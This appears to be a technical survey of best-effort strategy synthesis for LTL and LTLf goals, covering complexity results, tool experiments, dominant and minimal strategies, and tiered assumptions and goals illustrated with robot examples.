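Best-effort synthesis looks harder than ordinary synthesis because its definition covers all the alternatives to a strategy and all the environments for each. Formulating it directly in Strategy Logic, a language for quantifying over strategies, gives an upper bound of 4EXPTIME, which means four stacked exponentials. The 2020 decidability proof, which used automata to describe all best-effort strategies, gives the same bound. For an input of size 2, two stacked exponentials give 16, while four give a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

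Aminof and colleagues avoid this by computing a single best-effort strategy. Each of the three automata is at most doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, and so is their product, because multiplying their sizes only changes a constant in the exponent. For LTLf, every later step takes time linear in the size of the arena. LTL needs automata with a more complicated success condition for infinite traces, and solving the adversarial games takes time exponential in one parameter of that condition. That parameter is only singly exponential in the size of the formulas, so the total time is still doubly exponential.

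Best-effort synthesis is also at least as hard as ordinary synthesis, because a best-effort strategy enforces the goal whenever any strategy can. It is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTL and LTLf. The paper's subtitle, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", refers to this result.

### Experiments with LTLf tools

Methods with the same worst-case complexity can still differ greatly in running time. The journal article *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2025) compares several ways of computing enforcing, best-effort and dominant strategies (those that dominate all others). The variants behave very differently, and one adds only a minor overhead to standard synthesis.

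An earlier conference paper, *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), shows where the differences come from. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu built three variants of a tool called BeSyft, all of which store the arena symbolically, as Boolean formulas over a few variables instead of a list of states. They tested the variants on a game with an n-bit binary counter. In each round the environment may request an increment, which the agent grants or ignores, and the agent wants every bit to become 1. The assumption is that the environment makes at least K requests in a row. They ran 100 instances on a laptop, with n and K each ranging from 1 to 10 and a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

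None of the variants could solve an instance with more than 8 bits. At 8 bits they compared as follows:

| Variant | Translations from LTLf | Automata behind the arena | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 3 | Three, each minimised | 7 of 10 |
| Explicit-compositional | 2 | Three, built from the first two and minimised | 7 of 10 |
| Symbolic-compositional | 2 | Two, with no minimisation of their product | 10 of 10 |

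The symbolic-compositional variant was faster than the others by orders of magnitude. It translates ε and γ once each and obtains all three games from the same product by changing which states count as successes. Shrinking the automata further, which usually helps in synthesis, took more time than it saved.

Translation into automata took most of the running time, and the cooperative game took less than 10%. On some instances, best-effort synthesis was faster than a standard tool that solved ε → γ, because the tool had to translate the whole implication at once. If the counter starts at zero, an 8-bit counter needs 255 increments and the assumption guarantees at most 10, so no strategy enforces the goal in any of these instances, and the standard tool would only have returned "unrealizable".

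These comparisons used the solvers of 2023. *Engineering an LTLf synthesis tool* (Duret-Lutz, 2025) describes a synthesizer that outperforms existing tools on its benchmark suite. It translates the formula directly into a compact symbolic automaton and solves the game while building it. The relative overhead of best-effort synthesis could be larger against such a baseline.

### Experiments in planning domains

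In their paper on planning domains, De Giacomo and colleagues build the arena directly from the domain, as Aminof and colleagues had done for enforcing strategies, and translate only the goal. They add two error states, one for when the agent takes an unavailable action and one for when the environment reacts in a way the domain forbids. The problem is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal.

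Their example is a robot that builds an arch from blocks in a workspace it shares with a human. The human can move blocks after each of the robot's actions, so the robot has no enforcing strategy. In one execution of a best-effort strategy, the human first helps by placing a block. The robot then does nothing for a step, and the human puts one of its blocks back into storage. The robot replaces the block, the human helps again, and the robot completes the arch.

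In the experiments, the robot had to place up to 8 objects in a line at up to 1,000 locations, again with no enforcing strategy available. The time limit was 1,200 seconds. With one object, the 2021 algorithm, applied to an LTLf translation of the domain, handled at most 6 locations, whereas the new tool, BeSyftP, handled all 1,000. With three objects, the 2021 algorithm timed out immediately. The goal still limited BeSyftP, which handled only 10 locations with 6 objects, because adding objects lengthens the goal formula as well as enlarging the domain.

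De Giacomo and colleagues also compared BeSyftP's running time with that of tools that solve only one of the two games, using 10 locations and up to 6 objects. A tool that searched only for an enforcing strategy took 20 to 25% less time than BeSyftP, but it found none. BeSyftP took 10 to 15% longer than a tool that searched only for a cooperative strategy. Such a strategy may miss a guarantee that becomes available during the play. Each of the two 2023 papers measured computation time on a single family of problems, and neither measured how often the strategies reach their goals against real or simulated environments.

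## Where best effort leaves the agent's behaviour open

The definition of best effort rules out strictly dominated strategies, but it often leaves many others and gives no rule for choosing among them. It also places no requirement on the agent once the environment breaks the assumption or the goal becomes impossible.

### Strategies that dominate all others

In a version of the game matching pennies, the agent shows heads or tails, the environment then shows its own coin, and the agent wants the two to match. Showing heads succeeds against an environment that always shows heads and fails against one that always shows tails, and the reverse is true of showing tails. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are best-effort. In *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* (2023), Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin call the choice between two such strategies a "gamble", because each succeeds against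 some environments that defeat the other.

A dominant strategy is one that dominates every other agent strategy. It achieves the goal against every allowed environment strategy that some agent strategy can succeed against. All dominant strategies therefore succeed in the same cases, so it does not matter which one the agent uses. Every enforcing strategy is dominant, but a dominant strategy can also exist when no enforcing one does.

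The paper proves that a dominant strategy exists if and only if, at every history that ends with an environment move and where the agent cannot yet guarantee the goal, at most one agent move keeps the goal possible. If two moves keep it possible, one allowed environment strategy lets the agent reach the goal after the first move but defeats it after the second, and another does the reverse, so no agent strategy succeeds against both. If only one move keeps the goal possible, every best-effort strategy makes that move.

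The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans one of two rooms at each step. Before the robot chooses, the environment may add dirt to either room, both or neither. The goal is to clean all dirt in the step in which it appears. No strategy enforces this goal, because both rooms may become dirty at once. Aminof and colleagues give "clean Room A if it is dirty, otherwise clean Room B" as a dominant strategy.

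However, the example does not meet the paper's condition. In a step without dirt, cleaning either room keeps the goal possible. Suppose the environment starts with such a step, then dirties both rooms if the robot cleaned Room B but never adds dirt if it cleaned Room A. The proposed strategy fails, although a robot that began with Room A would have succeeded. The example works if the environment must add dirt to at least one room at every step. One dirty room then leaves the robot a single acceptable move, and two dirty rooms make the goal impossible.

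The original example also works if the environment is blind, meaning that it cannot react to the robot. Its moves then form a fixed sequence. If the dirt follows such a sequence, it makes no difference which room the robot cleans when neither is dirty, and the proposed strategy succeeds on every sequence that never dirties both rooms at once. Shaull Almagor and Orna Kupferman studied strategies for blind environments in 2020 under the name "good-enough synthesis", and Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner had introduced an equivalent notion in 2011. Aminof and colleagues consider the restriction to blind environments severe. It seems reasonable for dust, but not for the handler in the expense process, who reads the claim before deciding.

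Deciding whether a dominant strategy exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. An agent that only needs a strategy doesn't have to decide this, because if any dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. The 2023 algorithm therefore computes a best-effort strategy as before, then checks whether it is dominant so that the engineer knows.

In *Effective Approach to LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Multi-Tier Environments* (2024), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues report an error in this algorithm and in the 2021 algorithm it extends. Both algorithms, like the 2021 test for best effort, consider only complete rounds, so they can miss a guarantee the agent gains halfway through a round. The 2024 paper avoids the problem by letting the agent move first.

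### Costs and reliance on help

An engineer might want to choose among incomparable strategies by cost. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, study admissible, or undominated, strategies for a robot that tries to reach its goal at the lowest total cost. In one of their games, one route reaches the goal whatever the environment does, at a cost of at most 10. Another route costs only 1 if the environment helps, but may never reach the goal. Each route is part of an admissible strategy, so an admissible strategy can give up a guarantee of reaching the goal for a chance at a lower cost.

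The paper calls such strategies overly optimistic and instead proposes "admissible winning" strategies, which are admissible and also guarantee the goal whenever the robot can do so. It proves that admissible winning strategies always exist.

This kind of optimism can occur only when costs are included, because they make the risky route do better against a helpful environment. Otherwise, the safe route would strictly dominate it.

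But a definition without costs also leaves out differences that matter in practice. Muvvala and colleagues consider a robot that builds an arch near a human who may undo its work. Moving a cylinder costs two units, and every other action costs one. A best-effort strategy may put either a cylinder or a box on top, while some admissible strategies commit to the box.

Dominance also doesn't measure how much help a strategy needs from the environment. Suppose one route to a room has a single closed door and another has three, and the environment controls all the doors. A best-effort strategy may take either route. For FOND domains, *Do Your Best, but Don’t Take Too Many Chances* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Santini, 2025) introduces minimal best-effort strategies, which rely as little as possible on the environment's cooperation. The idea comes from Joker games, in which a player can use a joker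 to dictate the opponent's move and tries to use as few as possible. Minimal best-effort strategies always exist, and in the paper's experiments they took only slightly longer to compute than ordinary ones.

By this measure, the robot should presumably take the route with one door. That makes sense if the engineer knows nothing else about the doors. But a route that needs less help can still be less likely to succeed, for example if people always lock its one door.

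### When the environment breaks the assumption

Dominance depends only on how the agent's strategies perform against environment strategies that enforce the assumption. Once the environment breaks the assumption, no such environment strategy fits the history, so the agent can do anything from then on and its strategy will still be best-effort. The same is true of agent strategies that enforce the goal under the assumption.

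Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors* (2020), illustrate the problem with a robot that has to get from the lobby to the roof. It starts at the main elevator with enough battery for 20 steps, and the service elevator is 11 steps away. Once inside either elevator, it can recharge and is certain to reach the roof. The engineer expects the main elevator to arrive within 5 steps, while the service elevator may come at any time. Under this assumption, the strategy "wait for the main elevator until it comes or the battery runs out" enforces the goal. But if the main elevator is broken, the robot waits there until its battery is empty.

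The paper therefore gives the agent a second, exceptional assumption, which allows everything the expected one allows and more. In this example, it also allows for one of the elevators being broken. The agent looks for a strategy that enforces the goal under the expected assumption and is best-effort under the exceptional one. Waiting 5 steps and then going to the service elevator meets both requirements. Going there immediately is best-effort under the exceptional assumption, but does not enforce the goal under the expected one.

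Waiting 8 steps also meets both requirements, although the robot knows after 5 that the main elevator is broken. The timing of the service elevator may depend on what the robot does. Some environment strategy sends the service elevator at step 22 if the robot leaves after 5 steps but at step 19 if it leaves after 8, so the robot catches it only by waiting longer. An engineer may find this dependence absurd, but cannot exclude it with an LTL assumption that allows both arrival times. Such an assumption constrains each play separately, so it cannot require the arrival time to be the same however long the robot waits.

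The main result of the 2020 paper is that the agent always has a strategy that is best-effort under both the expected and the exceptional assumption, so there is no trade-off between them. To find one, the agent can take all the strategies that are best-effort under the expected assumption and pick one that no other strategy in this set strictly dominates under the exceptional assumption. Such a strategy always exists, and it is best-effort under the exceptional assumption among all strategies, not only those in the set. Aminof and colleagues compare this to finding the tallest professors by listing the tallest people and checking which of them are professors, though normally there is no reason to expect any professors on such a list.

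The proof that the choice is best-effort under both assumptions is short:

1. Let σ be the chosen strategy, and suppose that some σ′ strictly dominates it under the exceptional assumption.
2. The exceptional assumption allows every environment strategy that the expected one allows, so σ′ also dominates σ under the expected assumption.
3. Since σ is best-effort there, σ′ can do no better than σ, so σ′ is best-effort there too and was one of the candidates.
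4. But then a candidate strictly dominates σ under the exceptional assumption, which contradicts the choice of σ.

If the agent can enforce the goal under the expected assumption, preparing for exceptions therefore never costs it that guarantee.

The result depends on treating assumptions as sets of strategies. The paper gives a counterexample for an agent that makes its best effort for the implication from assumption to goal. In one situation, such an agent can satisfy the expected implication by turning a signal off at some point, which makes the assumption false. But it has a chance of satisfying the exceptional implication only if it keeps the signal on forever, so no strategy does both.

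### Several assumptions at once

*Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to strategies that are best-effort under any number of assumptions at once. If the assumptions contradict each other, there may be no such strategy. In matching pennies, for example, the agent must show heads if it assumes the environment will show heads, and tails if it assumes the opposite. But a strategy always exists if the assumptions form a chain, in which each allows everything that the previous one allows. Finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis.

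Every assumption in a chain can affect the solution. In one of the paper's examples, a drone responds to a chemical leak in one of three warehouses. It carries either 200 kilograms of neutralizer, enough for 2,000 kilograms of the chemical, or 100 kilograms each of neutralizer and fire extinguisher. It has to choose its load before it knows how large the leak is or whether there is a fire.

| Assumption | What may happen | Choice it settles |
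|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | Leaks of up to 2,000 kg in the primary warehouse, 1,000 kg in the secondary and 500 kg in the tertiary | Primary: neutralizer only |
| Middle | Also a fire in the primary or secondary warehouse | Secondary: mixed load |
| Broadest | Also leaks of up to 2,000 kg in the secondary or tertiary warehouse | Tertiary: neutralizer only |

Under the broadest assumption alone, either load would be best-effort for the secondary warehouse, because the mixed load cannot handle the largest leaks and the neutralizer cannot put out a fire. Adding the middle assumption rules out the neutralizer, since the mixed load is certain to work under that assumption.

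Better knowledge of the environment can also disqualify a strategy. In another of the paper's examples, a driver is halfway up a snowy road. If the engineer assumes only that the car may slip at any step, "keep driving forward" is best-effort. If the engineer adds that a car that slips and then tries to go forward again will be stuck forever, the strategy is no longer best-effort, because after one slip the driver could still go home, put on snow tires and possibly reach the destination. If the engineer tightens the assumption further, so that the car never slips, the strategy is best-effort again because it always works.

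Enforcing strategies remain enforcing, and dominant strategies remain dominant, when an assumption becomes tighter. An engineer who improves the model of the environment can therefore keep using them, but has to check whether a best-effort strategy is still best-effort.

The 2021 algorithm used automata on infinite trees, which are hard to implement efficiently. The 2024 paper replaces them with the two games of the basic best-effort algorithm, solved separately for each assumption in the chain, or "tier". While the agent is running, it keeps track of its position in all the games and chooses each move as follows:

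1. If it can guarantee the goal under some tiers, it follows the winning strategy for the broadest of them. This also guarantees the goal under all narrower tiers.
2. Otherwise, if it can still succeed with help under some tiers, it follows the cooperative strategy for the narrowest of them. All broader tiers allow the same help.

The work grows only linearly with the number of tiers, whereas it would grow exponentially if the algorithm combined all the games into one.

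The published procedure takes its winning strategies from games whose objective is that the assumption implies the goal, so a tier counts as won once the environment has broken the tier's assumption. Read literally, the procedure may then have the agent follow that tier's strategy and stop pursuing the goal, even though the agent could still succeed under a broader tier. To avoid this, an implementation should drop a tier as soon as the history rules it out.

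Aminof and colleagues tested their tool, MtSyft, on a version of the counter game with up to 100 tiers and a time limit of 300 seconds. For each counter size from 1 to 8 bits, it solved between 76 and 82 of 100 instances. It solved none with 9 or 10 bits, because just translating the goal took too long. When the tiers shared a large part, a variant that translated this part only once handled 20 tiers, while the basic tool timed out at 14. In all these games, granting every request is a best-effort strategy under every tier. The experiments therefore show that the method can handle many tiers, but do not test it on tiers that require different moves.

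A chain still leaves the agent's behaviour open once the environment breaks the broadest assumption. An engineer can prevent this by adding "true" as the last tier, since no environment can break it. The agent keeps every guarantee it had under the narrower tiers, by the theorem on chains. But the extra tier may not narrow the agent's choices much, because many moves may keep the goal possible when the environment can do anything.

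### After the goal becomes impossible

After a losing history, every strategy fails, so every continuation counts as best effort. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, state that a best-effort strategy then just prescribes some action whose preconditions hold.

This has a consequence for safety rules, though it is an inference from the definition and not a result in these papers. Suppose a robot's goal is "eventually deliver the parcel, and never block a fire exit". If someone pushes the robot in front of an exit, the second part is violated and the whole goal can no longer be met. A strategy that blocks exits for the rest of the day is then just as much best-effort as one that moves away. If someone destroys the parcel before the robot has blocked any exit, the goal is also impossible, and under the definition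 the robot no longer has any reason to keep the exits clear.

A best-effort strategy avoids causing the first failure if it can, because that would turn a winning or pending history into a losing one. An enforcing strategy never reaches a losing history as long as the assumption holds. Best effort therefore leaves the agent's behaviour open in exactly the situations it is meant for, where the agent cannot guarantee its goal.

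De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu propose tiered goals, which are lists of increasingly demanding objectives. Any trace that satisfies one objective also satisfies all the easier ones. At every point, an "adaptive" strategy enforces the most demanding objective it can. Among the ways to do so, it chooses one that could still satisfy the most demanding further objective.

In one example, a robot should clean Office D, preferably also Lab II, and ideally Lab II first. The lab lies behind gates that the building manager may close. The robot cleans the office first because it might otherwise get locked in, then cleans the lab if the gates are open. An ordinary best-effort strategy for the office alone could stop after cleaning it, and one for both rooms could risk getting locked in. The number of games the algorithm solves grows with the square of the number of objectives.

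For the delivery robot, the easier objective could be to follow the safety rule, and the harder one to follow the rule and deliver the parcel. If someone destroys the parcel, the rule still applies. But a single breach of the rule makes both objectives impossible, so the definition no longer requires anything of the robot, and the strategy that the algorithm computes stops. That may be better than acting arbitrarily, but a robot that stops in front of a fire exit keeps blocking it. An engineer could add easier objectives such as "at most one breach" and "at most two breaches", but the rule would still stop applying once the number of breaches exceeded the highest limit.

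Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, drop the requirement that objectives form a chain and give each one a weight. In their example, a robot should visit five rooms of equal value. One path is certain to lead to Room 1. On the other, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. "Max-guarantee" synthesis chooses the first path, because Room 1 is the only objective the robot can guarantee in advance. "Max-observation" synthesis chooses the second, which ensures two rooms in either case. An incremental version recalculates after every history and takes any opportunity to ensure more.

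Separate objectives help the delivery robot after a breach, because it loses the value of the rule but can still earn the value of the delivery. A second breach, though, does not reduce the total further. Other objectives can also outweigh the rule. Suppose the rule has a weight of 1 and two deliveries have weights of 0.6 each. If the robot can either keep the rule and deliver nothing or break it and make both deliveries, it does better by breaking it. An engineer can prevent this by fixing a set of objectives that the strategy must guarantee, but only if some strategy can guarantee them.

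These methods also lose best effort's ability to distinguish between strategies when none can guarantee success, because they count only the value that the agent can ensure against the worst environment. The traveller in the expense process cannot ensure approval, so every strategy has a value of zero, and never choosing a category scores the same as submitting a well-documented claim.

Cao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,145 specifications that no strategy can satisfy in full, and each method solved more than 1,000 of them within 300 seconds. Max-observation synthesis ensured a higher value than max-guarantee synthesis in 16 cases.

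They also mention 2020 work by Rayna Dimitrova, Mahsa Ghasemi and Ufuk Topcu that is closer to what the delivery robot needs. It treats safety properties as soft constraints, which the agent may violate temporarily. In LTL, an engineer could write a recoverable rule as "eventually the exits are always clear". This rule can still be satisfied after any finite number of breaches, so it doesn't forbid any particular breach. The engineer could add the strict rule "the exits are always clear" as the harder of two tiers. But the 2025 method for tiered goals cannot use this pair, because on a finite trace the recoverable rule only requires the exits to be clear at the last step.
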